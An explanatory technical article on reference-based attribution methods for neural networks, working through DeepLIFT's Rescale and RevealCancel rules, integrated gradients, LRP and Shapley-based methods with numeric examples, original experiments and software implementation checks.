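# Reference-Based Attribution for Neural Networks: DeepLIFT and Related Methods

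## Why a prediction is explained against a reference

Reference-based attribution methods explain individual predictions of a neural network. The user picks a second input, called the reference input, and runs the network on both. The method then divides the difference between the two outputs among the input features. Each feature receives a signed number, called its attribution or contribution score, that measures how far the feature moved the output from the reference output. DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) and integrated gradients are the best-known of these methods. Researchers have applied them to photographs, text, molecules and DNA sequences, and security analysts have used them on malware and network traffic.

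Attribution starts with a trained network, one input, and one output score to explain. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) write the input as x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and the reference input, which they and many others call the baseline, as x′. They define an attribution as a list of n numbers in which the i-th is the contribution of xᵢ to the prediction F(x). A feature is whatever the network takes in at one position, such as the brightness of a pixel, a letter of DNA, or the number of times a program makes some system call. Each attribution covers one prediction, right or wrong. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn that such scores are causal effects only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state.

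### What the network computes

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, a weighted sum of the layer's inputs plus a constant called the bias, and then applies a nonlinear function to z. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. A ReLU that outputs 0 is called inactive. Older choices such as the sigmoid are S-shaped and flatten at both ends. Without these nonlinear functions, the network would compute a single weighted sum and be easy to explain, because each feature would contribute its weight times its value.

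The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called the logit. A softmax, or often a sigmoid when there are two classes, then turns the logits into probabilities. Sarpong and Commey explain the logit in problems with several classes. A practical reason to prefer the logit is that a sigmoid maps logits of 10 and 20 both to probabilities within 0.0001 of 1, so a feature that doubles the logit from 10 to 20 barely changes the probability.

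The gradient has one slope per feature, the partial derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ, which is the rate at which the score changes when xᵢ alone changes by a tiny amount. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all of these slopes in a single backward pass. In a linear model, the slope is the feature's coefficient, and people who debug linear models look at the product of each coefficient and its feature value. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore consider the same product, xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ, called gradient times input, a reasonable starting point for deep networks.

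*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), the first DeepLIFT preprint, also interprets the product of gradient and input as a first-order Taylor approximation of the change in output from setting the input to zero. The approximation extends the slope at the actual input in a straight line back to zero, so it can be badly off if the function bends between those two points.

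### Saturation

The first problem with gradient times input is that it misses contributions where the function is flat. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), the main DeepLIFT paper, shows this with a two-input network whose output is y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂). When both inputs are 0, the ReLU receives 1 and y is 0. When both are 1, the ReLU receives −1 and outputs 0, so y is 1. The change in the inputs accounts for the whole rise in y. Yet at (1, 1) a small change to either input leaves the ReLU inactive, so both gradients are 0 and gradient times input is 0 for both features.

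Removing features one at a time does no better. At (0, 1) the ReLU receives exactly 0 and y is still 1, and the same holds at (1, 0). This method would also score both inputs at zero, because either one alone is enough to keep y at 1.

A nearly flat function causes the same problem. Sarpong and Commey use f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at x = 1. Saturation can also hide a drop. In the 2016 preprint, a small network outputs 0.5 on its reference input, where a hidden ReLU has an activation of 2. On the input (−1, −1), that ReLU is inactive, which lowers the output to 0.1, but the gradient there is zero.

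Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, found saturation in a working model, the 22-layer image classifier Inception, as well as in toy networks. They took thirty random ImageNet photographs, scaled each one from black up to full brightness, and recorded the score of the top class along the way. The score flattened for every image, and for most of them it did so by the time the pixels had reached a fifth of their real intensity. The scores before the softmax and the activations of intermediate layers flattened too, so the softmax cannot be the only cause.

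For example, Inception labelled one of their photographs "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938, but most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those areas raised the score slightly, to 0.9966, so the gradient had highlighted pixels that the prediction did not need. The researchers hypothesize that the slopes of important features flatten only once the network has learned those features well and the input lies far from the decision boundary. If they are right, the gradient is least informative about the network's most confident predictions.

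### Thresholding

The second fault is that gradient times input can jump abruptly. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single ReLU with a bias of −10, whose output is ReLU(x − 10). The slope is 0 below x = 10 and 1 above it, so gradient times input jumps from 0 to just over 10 as x crosses the threshold, even though the output is still close to 0.

| x | Output | Gradient times input for x | Amount left to the bias |
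|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.1 | 0.1 | 10.1 | −10 |
| 12 | 2 | 12 | −10 |

The two right-hand columns add up to the output. But the bias is a constant inside the network, not a feature of the input, so a user who sees only the feature scores gets a total of 10.1 when the output is 0.1.

Shrikumar and colleagues saw the same jump in a network they had trained to detect motifs, short DNA patterns that regulatory proteins bind to. They compared each method's score for a stretch of DNA with the strength of the match, measured as the log-odds that the stretch came from the motif rather than from random background. Scores from gradient times input jumped at a log-odds of about 7 and, above that, barely differed between stronger and weaker matches. Some weak matches also scored too high.

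Both faults exist, but it is less clear how often they affect attributions in practice. Shrikumar and colleagues tested several methods on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by using each to choose which pixels to erase so that one digit would turn into another. Integrated gradients avoids both faults by averaging the slope along the straight line from the reference input to the actual one, yet it did about as well as plain gradient times input. They inferred that neither fault is common on that data. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) cites earlier theoretical and experimental work in which integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and similar methods behave much like gradient times input on deep ReLU networks. The toy cases show that the gradient can fail completely, and the camera photograph shows that it can fail in a real classifier, but someone with a different network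 and different data cannot assume that it has failed there.

### Asking what changed

Both faults arise because a gradient describes the function at one point, while the user wants to explain a finite change. Reference-based methods fix this by choosing a reference input, measuring how much the output differs between it and the actual input, and dividing that difference among the input features.

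With (0, 0) as the reference input, the saturated network's output at (1, 1) is 1 above its reference output, even though the function is flat there. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both assign half of this difference to each input. For the ReLU with the bias of −10 and a reference of x = 0, the output at x = 10.1 is 0.1 above the reference output, so x receives 0.1. In both cases the scores add up to the output minus the reference output. This property is called completeness, or summation-to-delta in the DeepLIFT papers.

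Sundararajan and colleagues justify the use of a reference by pointing to how people assign blame. Someone who blames an outcome on a cause implicitly compares it with what would have happened without the cause. A network's input can't simply be left out, because every input position has to hold some number, so the reference input represents its absence. For a photograph, the reference might be a black image. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users ask themselves "what am I interested in measuring differences against?", and the answer varies with the problem.

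Gradient times input implicitly measures from an input of all zeros, as Shrikumar and colleagues point out, so its users accept that reference without choosing it. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) identifies a baseline for each of the gradient-based methods it examines and calls the issue long overlooked. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark of small models with known correct attributions, also computes those attributions relative to a baseline, which is zero unless stated otherwise.

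Attributions can be zero in a flat region even when they are measured against a reference. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), a paper on language models, considers ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) at the input (0, 0). The unit is inactive there and the gradient is zero, although a moderate increase in either feature would activate it. Integrated gradients can also be zero if the whole line from the reference to the input lies in the flat region. The paper counts this as a failure, but in that case the network's output is 0 at both the reference and the input, so there is no difference to attribute. Zero is therefore correct as an explanation of the difference between the two outputs, though it doesn't show what could change the output.

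### Small changes and contributions

People often confuse those two kinds of question, even when the model has no flat regions or thresholds. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* with a linear model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments: C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂.

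Suppose the person asks where to put the next dollar. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment is almost ten times as good, regardless of how much money is already in either. If the person has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, and asks where the final 115,000 came from, the ranking reverses. The first investment contributed 105,000 and the second 10,000, and both answers are correct because they address different questions. (The paper gives the second contribution as 1,000, which does not fit its total.)

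Ancona and colleagues call the slopes a local attribution and the contributions a global one. These terms can be confusing because others, including Sarpong and Commey, use "local" for any explanation of a single prediction, which covers both. The choice between slopes and contributions depends on the user's question. Slopes suit someone who wants to know how to alter an input to change the output, as in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that cause large errors. Contributions suit someone who wants to know what a particular prediction was based on, such as an analyst who looks at a malware alert and asks which properties of the file raised its score.

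Unlike a slope, a contribution depends on the reference. The contributions of 105,000 and 10,000 come from comparing the portfolio with investing nothing. If the reference instead holds 100,000 in the first investment and nothing in the second, the first contributes zero and the second contributes the entire difference of 10,000. The slopes are still 1.05 and 10. In a linear model, each contribution is the coefficient times the feature's difference from its reference value, so the reference settles how the total is divided. In a nonlinear network, the same total can be divided in many ways, because completeness fixes only the sum of the scores.

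### Origins of the methods

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the idea of passing a prediction backward through a network in portions in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and redistributes it one layer at a time, keeping the total constant, until it reaches the pixels. Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints that many different formulas can satisfy. They already treated contributions as relative to a neutral state, the inputs at which the classifier is maximally uncertain and its score is zero.

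The 2016 DeepLIFT preprint showed that one of the LRP formulas reduces to gradient times input when all the activation functions are piecewise linear, as ReLUs are, and the calculation includes the bias terms. In such networks, that formula shares the faults of gradient times input. DeepLIFT kept the backward pass but worked with each unit's difference-from-reference, which is its activation on the actual input minus its activation on the reference input. Later in 2016, *Gradients of Counterfactuals* introduced integrated gradients. Economists had known its formula since 1974 as the Aumann–Shapley method for dividing the cost of a shared project.

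Shrikumar and colleagues presented DeepLIFT, and Sundararajan and colleagues presented integrated gradients, at the 2017 International Conference on Machine Learning. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. Shrikumar and colleagues objected that integrated gradients takes more computation and can still produce highly misleading results.

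## Computing DeepLIFT scores step by step

DeepLIFT runs the network forward twice and then makes one pass backward. The calculation has five steps:

1. Run the network on the reference input and record every neuron's activation.
2. Run it on the actual input, record the activations again, and subtract. Every neuron now has a difference-from-reference, written Δ.
3. Use a propagation rule to assign a multiplier to each connection between a neuron and its immediate inputs.
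4. Start at the output of interest and combine the multipliers backward, layer by layer, until each input feature has a single multiplier for that output.
5. Multiply each feature's multiplier by the feature's own difference-from-reference. The products are the contribution scores.

The user chooses the reference input, the output to explain and the propagation rule, and the method calculates everything else. This includes the reference activations of the hidden neurons, which come from the first forward pass.

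### Multipliers and their chain rule

Suppose that t is the output neuron and that x₁, …, xₙ are neurons that together determine its activation. They can be the input features or all the neurons of one hidden layer. DeepLIFT gives each of them a contribution C(xᵢ, t), and the contributions must satisfy completeness:

C(x₁, t) + C(x₂, t) + … + C(xₙ, t) = Δt

In the 2016 preprint, Shrikumar and colleagues also require that the set contain no redundant neurons. Including both a hidden layer and the layer below it would count the same change twice.

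The multiplier is the contribution per unit of change:

m(x, t) = C(x, t) / Δx

A feature that rose by 2 and contributed 6 has a multiplier of 3. A partial derivative is the same kind of ratio for an infinitesimal change, while a multiplier covers the whole distance from the reference activation to the actual one. Multipliers also combine as derivatives do. If the features xᵢ feed a hidden layer y₁, y₂, …, and that layer feeds t, then

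m(xᵢ, t) = m(xᵢ, y₁) · m(y₁, t) + m(xᵢ, y₂) · m(y₂, t) + …

Shrikumar and colleagues call this the chain rule for multipliers, and it preserves completeness. Multiplying both sides by Δxᵢ and summing over all the features shows why. For each hidden neuron yⱼ, the terms m(xᵢ, yⱼ) · Δxᵢ add up to Δyⱼ because the contributions to yⱼ are complete. That leaves the sum of m(yⱼ, t) · Δyⱼ over the hidden neurons, which equals Δt for the same reason. A propagation rule that satisfies completeness at each layer therefore satisfies it for the whole network.

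The backward pass is ordinary backpropagation with some of the slopes replaced, so it takes about as much computation as a gradient. It also produces multipliers for every layer. The official implementation, Kundaje Lab's *DeepLIFT*, can stop the pass at any layer, and its documentation suggests that some vision tasks give better results with scores for a higher convolutional layer than for pixels.

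### The Linear and Rescale rules

The Linear rule covers weighted sums. For y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, subtracting the reference activation gives Δy = w₁Δx₁ + w₂Δx₂ + …, and the bias b cancels, so it receives no score. Each input contributes wᵢΔxᵢ, so its multiplier is its weight wᵢ. The rule applies to dense layers, where every neuron receives every activation of the layer below, and to convolutional layers, which slide one small set of weights across the input.

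The Rescale rule covers nonlinear functions of one input, such as the ReLU and the sigmoid. If y = f(x), then x is the only possible source of the change in y, so completeness forces C(x, y) = Δy and

m(x, y) = Δy / Δx

On a graph of f, this is the slope of the line joining the reference point to the actual point. When the two points nearly coincide, the division becomes numerically unstable. The ratio approaches the derivative of f as Δx shrinks, so programs use the gradient instead. Captum, Meta's attribution library for PyTorch, switches when the difference is below 10⁻¹⁰ unless the user sets another threshold.

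These two rules are enough for the saturated network from the previous section, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂), at the input (1, 1) with the reference (0, 0). The forward passes give:

| Quantity | Reference (0, 0) | Actual (1, 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = 1 − i₁ − i₂ | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| h = ReLU(z) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| y = 1 − h | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The Linear rule gives a multiplier of −1 from each input to z and from h to y. The Rescale rule gives a multiplier of (−1)/(−2) = 0.5 from z to h. The chain rule then gives (−1) · 0.5 · (−1) = 0.5 for each input. Both inputs changed by 1, so each scores 0.5, and the scores add up to the output difference of 1. A gradient calculation differs only in the factor from z to h, which is 0.

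The multiplier from z to h depends on both inputs. At (1, 0), z and h both fall from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is 1, i₁ scores 1 and i₂ scores 0. Changing i₂ to 1 as well halves the score of i₁, although i₁ has not changed. A feature's scores can differ in this way between predictions because each score describes the feature's part in one particular combination of inputs.

The shares need not be equal. In the toy network from the 2016 preprint, the output drops from 0.5 to 0.1, and DeepLIFT attributes a third of the drop to one input and two thirds to the other. Both scores are negative, which users sometimes misread. Kundaje Lab explains that a negative score means the input helped push the output below its reference value, and that unimportant inputs have scores near zero.

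### The minimum function

Under the Rescale rule, though, an input can score zero and still matter. Shrikumar and colleagues show this with a small network that computes the minimum of two inputs:

o = i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂)

If i₁ is larger than i₂, the ReLU outputs i₁ − i₂ and the network subtracts this from i₁, so o equals i₂. If i₁ is smaller, the ReLU outputs 0 and o equals i₁. For the input (3, 1), the ReLU receives 2 and outputs 2, so o is 1. For the reference input (0, 0), the ReLU's input, its output and o are all 0.

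The Rescale multiplier for the ReLU is 2/2 = 1. The input i₁ affects o along two routes. The direct route has a multiplier of 1, and the route through the ReLU has a multiplier of 1 · 1 · (−1) = −1, so the total is 0. The input i₂ affects o only through the ReLU, with a multiplier of (−1) · 1 · (−1) = 1. The scores are therefore 0 for i₁ and 1 for i₂.

The total is right, but Shrikumar and colleagues consider its division between the inputs misleading. i₂ affects the output only by cancelling part of i₁ inside the ReLU. If i₁ were 0, the ReLU would receive −1 and stay inactive, so i₂ would contribute nothing. The score of i₂ thus depends entirely on the presence of i₁, but i₁ gets no credit for this.

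### RevealCancel

They designed the RevealCancel rule for such cancellations. It splits each neuron's difference-from-reference into a positive part Δx⁺ and a negative part Δx⁻, which add up to Δx. For a weighted sum, the terms wᵢΔxᵢ above zero form the positive part and those below zero form the negative part. At a nonlinear function y = f(x) with reference activation x⁰, the rule then computes a separate effect for each part:

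Δy⁺ = ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰)] + ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]

Δy⁻ = ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰)] + ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁺)]

The first bracket in each line is the effect of adding that part alone, and the second is its effect when the other part is already present. The rule averages the two, so Δy⁺ and Δy⁻ are the Shapley values of the two parts, meaning their average effects over both possible orders of adding them. The multipliers are Δy⁺/Δx⁺ for the positive part and Δy⁻/Δx⁻ for the negative part, so the backward pass now carries two multipliers for each neuron.

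In the minimum network at (3, 1), the ReLU receives a positive part of 3 from i₁ and a negative part of −1 from i₂. Its reference activation is 0. The formulas give:

Δy⁺ = ½ (3 − 0) + ½ (2 − 0) = 2.5

Δy⁻ = ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (2 − 3) = −0.5

These add up to 2, the change in the ReLU's output. The network subtracts that output, so i₁ gets 3 from its direct route and −2.5 through the ReLU, or 0.5 in total. The second input also gets 0.5. In general, RevealCancel assigns half the minimum to each input of this network.

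The split also changes the Linear rule. Each input's weight now goes to the positive or negative part of the output, depending on the sign of its term. A hidden neuron can have a positive part of 3 and a negative part of −3, so its own difference is zero even though its inputs changed. A multiplier of zero would satisfy completeness, but it would stop attribution from passing through the neuron to anything below it. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore give half of the weight to each part in that case.

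If all the terms that reach a neuron have the same sign, nothing cancels, and RevealCancel gives the same result as Rescale. In the saturated network, for example, both inputs lower z, so their scores stay at 0.5. RevealCancel only approximates the Shapley values of the features, because it compares the two parts at each neuron and not the individual inputs within each part.

### The same minimum under other methods

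The minimum at (3, 1) separates the common methods into two camps:

| Method | Score for i₁ = 3 | Score for i₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT with Rescale | 0 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT with RevealCancel | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Integrated gradients follows the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), where i₂ is always the smaller input, so the slope for i₁ is always 0. The Shapley value averages over both orders of switching the inputs. In either order, the minimum stays at 0 after the first switch and rises to 1 after the second, so each input averages 0.5.

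Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals at each ReLU during the backward pass. In this network, the signal that reaches the ReLU is −1, so the method discards it. Only the direct route remains, so all the importance goes to i₁, which is the larger input here.

Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function at the input (1, 3), where integrated gradients assigns the whole change to the smaller input, which they call the critical variable. They find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer that result to an equal split. A user who wants to know which input limited the output has a reason to prefer it, because raising the larger input would change nothing. An equal split makes more sense for a user who wants to know what the output depended on, since setting either input to zero would have made the output zero. A security analyst whose detector responds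 only when two properties occur together would probably want to see both attributions.

The scores can also depend on how the network is implemented. Captum supports only the Rescale rule for activation functions, which gives (0, 1) for the subtraction and ReLU above. For PyTorch's built-in minimum operation, Captum has a separate symmetric rule that averages over the two orders of switching and gives (0.5, 0.5). The two versions produce identical outputs on every input, which illustrates the objection that DeepLIFT can give equivalent networks different scores.

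### When Rescale is the better choice

A drawback of RevealCancel is that it can give scores to inputs of a neuron that never fired. Take the ReLU with a bias of −10 from the previous section, with a reference of x = 0, and suppose some inputs push x up by 12 while others push it down by 8. The net difference is 4, which is below the threshold of 10, so the ReLU outputs 0, as it does on the reference input. Rescale gives a multiplier of 0/4 = 0, so nothing passes back through this neuron.

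RevealCancel gives Δy⁺ = ½ (2 − 0) + ½ (0 − 0) = 1, because the positive part alone would have reached 12 and activated the neuron. The negative part gets −1 because it prevented this activation. The two contributions sum to zero, but the features that produced them still receive scores of opposite signs.

Those scores are useful if the suppression matters to the prediction. If a below-threshold signal is only noise, as Shrikumar and colleagues put it, Rescale is the better choice because it gives both parts a score of zero. A neuron in an early convolutional layer often detects a small pattern, and near misses occur all over an input by chance. Deeper dense layers combine the detected patterns, so cancellation there is more likely to reflect the logic of the task. A user can apply one rule in some layers and the other rule in the rest.

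### Products and maxima

Some networks contain operations that neither a weighted sum nor a one-input function can describe. Recurrent networks such as LSTMs, which process a sequence one element at a time, use gates that multiply one activation by another. For a product y = x₁x₂, the 2016 preprint divides the change evenly wherever both factors are responsible for it, with multipliers

m(x₁, y) = x₂⁰ + ½Δx₂ and m(x₂, y) = x₁⁰ + ½Δx₁

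Suppose the factors rise from 2 and 3 to 4 and 5, so the product rises from 6 to 20. The multipliers are 4 and 3, and the contributions are 8 and 6, which add up to the change of 14. Plain gradients at the actual input would give contributions of 10 and 8, which add up to 18, not 14. Kundaje Lab warns about this problem in DeepExplain, a package by Ancona and colleagues that uses ordinary gradients for such operations. Captum uses the symmetric division and extends it to products of matrices. Other researchers treat the gate as a fixed weight and give all the credit to the other factor, which here would receive the whole 14.

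Maxima are harder, and the 2017 paper lists them as an open question. The 2016 preprint assigned the whole change to whichever neuron is largest on the actual input. Suppose two neurons have activations of 5 and 0 on the reference input and 1 and 3 on the actual input. The maximum falls from 5 to 3, and the preprint's rule assigns the drop of 2 to the second neuron, even though its activation rose. Captum instead assigns the change to the neuron that was largest on the reference input when the maximum falls, and to the neuron that is largest on the actual input when the maximum rises. In this example, it assigns −2 to the first neuron, whose activation fell.

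### Which output to explain

Completeness also limits how large the scores can be. A sigmoid output lies between 0 and 1, so if it is 0.5 on the reference input, the features have at most 0.5 to share. Shrikumar and colleagues use the example σ(x₁ + x₂), where σ is the sigmoid and both reference values are 0. At x₁ = 50 and x₂ = 0 the output is almost exactly 1, and x₁ scores 0.5. At (100, 100) the output is again almost exactly 1, and each feature scores 0.25. The first feature pushes the logit up twice as hard in the second case, yet its score has halved. (The 2017 paper gives the second output as close to 0, which is a slip, since two scores of 0.25 only fit an output of 1.)

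They avoid this by explaining the logit. The logit differs from its reference value by 50 in the first case and 200 in the second, and x₁ scores 50 and 100 respectively. Logit scores are therefore comparable across inputs, which matters when ranking or averaging them. For regression models, whose last layer is already linear, Kundaje Lab recommends explaining the output itself.

Packages differ in whether they include the final activation function by default. The R package in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) ignores it by default. Captum computes scores for whatever the model returns, and the example in its documentation is an image classifier that returns class probabilities. A user who wants scores for the logit has to pass Captum a model without the final softmax.

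With several classes, the logit has a drawback of its own. A softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a feature that adds 2 to every logit changes no probability. It would nevertheless score 2 for each class. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the feature's mean contribution over all n classes:

C′(x, cᵢ) = C(x, cᵢ) − (1/n) [C(x, c₁) + … + C(x, cₙ)]

If a feature contributes 5, 4 and 0 to three logits, its mean contribution is 3, so its normalized scores are 2, 1 and −3. The feature raised the second logit by 4, which is only 1 more than its average effect across the three classes. The normalized scores for a class add up to the change in its logit minus the change in the average logit, so completeness has to be checked against that difference. The 2016 preprint gets the same result by subtracting the mean across classes from the weights that lead into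 the softmax, which leaves the network's probabilities unchanged.

### The original experiments

The experiments in the 2016 preprint were small. Shrikumar and colleagues trained an image network on 64-by-64-pixel pictures from 200 classes and compared heatmaps by eye. They also trained a network to distinguish 200-letter DNA sequences containing both the patterns GATA and CAGATG from sequences containing only one. DeepLIFT gave high scores to both patterns, while gradient times input missed GATA.

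The 2017 paper, which introduced RevealCancel, tested the methods more systematically. For the digit-erasing test, the researchers trained a network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer to 99.2% test accuracy on MNIST. To turn an 8 into a 3 or a 6, for example, they subtracted each pixel's score for the target class from its score for the original class. They erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels, or a fifth of the image. They then measured how far the log-odds had moved from the original class toward the target, using 1,000 test images of the original digit.

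DeepLIFT with RevealCancel moved the log-odds further than the other backpropagation methods did. Using Rescale on various layers instead made the results worse. Integrated gradients did equally well with 5 and 10 steps along the line, so a coarse calculation probably didn't cause its weaker result. Guided Backpropagation did poorly, perhaps because it discards the negative evidence that distinguishes one digit from another. Erasing a pixel sets it to the black background, which was also the reference for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. The test therefore measured the kind of change those scores describe, and it is weaker evidence about other uses.

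The DNA experiment used simulated sequences, so the researchers knew where the relevant patterns were. They generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies each of the motifs for two regulatory proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter of the sequences had both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1, and a quarter neither. One network learned to predict whether both motifs were present, whether GATA1 was, and whether TAL1 was. The reference input held the average frequency of each letter at every position, and the researchers also tried shuffled sequences as references.

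For each test sequence, they took the five best matches to each motif and added up the scores within each match. A good method should give TAL1 matches high scores in the TAL1 task and low ones in the GATA1 task, with higher scores for stronger matches. In the task that requires both motifs, it should give matches to both high scores, and higher ones when the two motifs occur together.

Guided Backpropagation times input gave TAL1 positive scores in the GATA1 task, where TAL1 is irrelevant, and did not show that the two motifs work together. In the task that requires both motifs, gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a score of zero or less. That task resembles the minimum function because neither motif is enough on its own. RevealCancel corrected these mistaken scores.

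However, using RevealCancel in every layer produced noisy scores. The researchers got cleaner results by using it only in the dense layer and using Rescale in the two convolutional layers. They attribute the improvement to Rescale suppressing noise, because if a convolutional neuron that detects a particular motif does not fire, the input it received was probably random.

The best combination of rules differed between the two tasks, and the method's developers designed both tests. Kundaje Lab made the mixed version the default for genomics and uses RevealCancel throughout in its MNIST example. Neither experiment shows which version suits other kinds of data. It is reasonable to compute both and look at the features on which they disagree, because those features are involved in cancellation.

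### Software and the completeness check

In practice, the choice between Rescale and RevealCancel often depends on the software. Most packages work by overriding a framework's gradient operations, and RevealCancel is hard to implement that way. According to Kundaje Lab, Captum, DeepExplain and DeepSHAP (a version of DeepLIFT that averages over several references) lack it. The Kundaje Lab code has RevealCancel but supports fewer types of layer, and its developers tested it with versions of Keras and TensorFlow that are now old. Koenen and Wright's R package offers both rules, with Rescale as the default. Anyone who implements RevealCancel from their paper should check the formula against the original, because its last term uses the wrong part of the difference.

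Completeness gives a simple way to test any implementation, by checking whether the scores add up to the output difference. tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a tutorial for a DNA analysis library, includes an example of an error this test can catch. Packages that override gradients keep a list of nonlinear layers and treat any layer missing from the list as linear. The tutorial uses BPNet, a network that predicts where proteins bind along a stretch of DNA. For BPNet's simpler output, the total number of bound fragments, the gap between the sum of the scores and the output difference was below 2 × 10⁻⁷. For its other output, the shape of the binding profile, the calculation included a custom layer that was missing from the list, and the gap rose to between 0.66 and 1.40.

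The faulty scores produced pictures that looked plausible. When the sequence contained a strong GATA2 motif, they highlighted the right letters but exaggerated their size. They also highlighted a weaker version of the motif, but this highlighting disappeared once the layer was on the list. The network's predicted profile for that sequence had hardly any peak, so only the corrected scores matched the prediction.

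Rounding alone also causes small gaps. In the tutorial, these reached about 10⁻⁴ on a GPU and were far smaller on a CPU or with double precision. According to tangermeme, gaps that routinely exceed 0.01 suggest a missing layer. tangermeme warns users about large gaps. The version of Captum used in the tutorial did not, and Captum still reports the gap only on request. Captum's current code recognizes many more operations than a list of layers would cover, including products and softmax, but it uses ordinary gradients for any it does not recognize.

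Captum's check can also flag correct scores. DNA analysts often adjust the multipliers with a custom function because one letter at a position excludes the other three. Captum measures the gap after that adjustment, and in the tutorial it reported gaps of 2 to 4 for correct scores. The check has to run on the unadjusted scores, separately for each reference. Even then it tests only the total, so the scores (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) for the minimum both pass.

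## Choosing between DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, LRP and Shapley methods

Methods that satisfy completeness can differ in their scores, the computation they need and the networks they can handle. On some networks, however, the choice makes no difference because their formulas become equivalent.

### The formulas

Integrated gradients moves the input in a straight line from the reference input x′ to the actual input x and averages the gradient along the way. Sundararajan and colleagues define the score of feature i as

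IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the reference input to 1 at the actual input. In the saturated network y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂), with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the point on the line at α is (α, α). The gradient for each input is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that. The average gradient is 0.5, so each input scores 0.5. In practice, programs average the gradient at a limited number of points on the line.

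LRP starts from the output score itself, not from a difference. Its ε-rule, the version that Ancona and colleagues analyze, computes the relevance r of neuron i from the relevances of the neurons j in the next layer:

rᵢ = Σⱼ [wⱼᵢxᵢ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ))] · rⱼ

Here zⱼ is the weighted sum that neuron j receives, including its bias, wⱼᵢxᵢ is the part of that sum that comes from neuron i, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Each neuron passes its relevance down in proportion to the terms of its weighted sum. For ReLU(x − 10) at x = 12, the weighted sum and the output are both 2. If ε is negligible, x receives (12/2) · 2 = 12 and the bias receives −10, the same as with gradient times input.

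The Shapley value switches the features from their reference values to their actual values one at a time, in every possible order. For n features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [F(i and all features before it switched) − F(only the features before it switched)]

where the sum runs over all n! orders. DeepSHAP approximates this by running DeepLIFT against each reference in a set D and averaging the scores:

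φᵢ(x) = (1/|D|) Σ φᵢ(x, x′)

where the sum runs over the references x′ in D and φᵢ(x, x′) is the DeepLIFT score against one of them. The total is the output minus the average output over the references.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, explain how DeepLIFT's rules relate to the Shapley value. At each neuron, a rule sorts the inputs into groups, computes the exact Shapley value of each group, and divides that value among the group's inputs in proportion to their terms. Rescale puts all inputs in one group, and RevealCancel uses two, one for positive terms and one for negative. More groups would come closer to the Shapley values of the individual inputs, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of groups.

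### One backward pass with different slopes

Ancona and colleagues proved that ε-LRP and DeepLIFT with Rescale differ from ordinary backpropagation only in replacing the slope of each nonlinear function with a ratio. In ordinary backpropagation, the gradient of an output with respect to a feature is a sum over all the paths that connect them. Each path contributes the product of its weights and the slopes of the nonlinear functions along it. In this table, z is the value passed to the nonlinear function f on the actual input, and z⁰ is the value passed to it on the reference input.

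| Method | Factor at each nonlinearity | Final multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | f′(z) | xᵢ |
| ε-LRP | f(z) / z | xᵢ |
| DeepLIFT with Rescale | (f(z) − f(z⁰)) / (z − z⁰) | xᵢ − x′ᵢ |
| Integrated gradients | f′(z), with the full gradient averaged over the line | xᵢ − x′ᵢ |

A programmer can implement ε-LRP or Rescale by overriding the gradient of each nonlinear function and letting the framework compute the rest. Ancona and colleagues' TensorFlow example for ε-LRP takes five lines.

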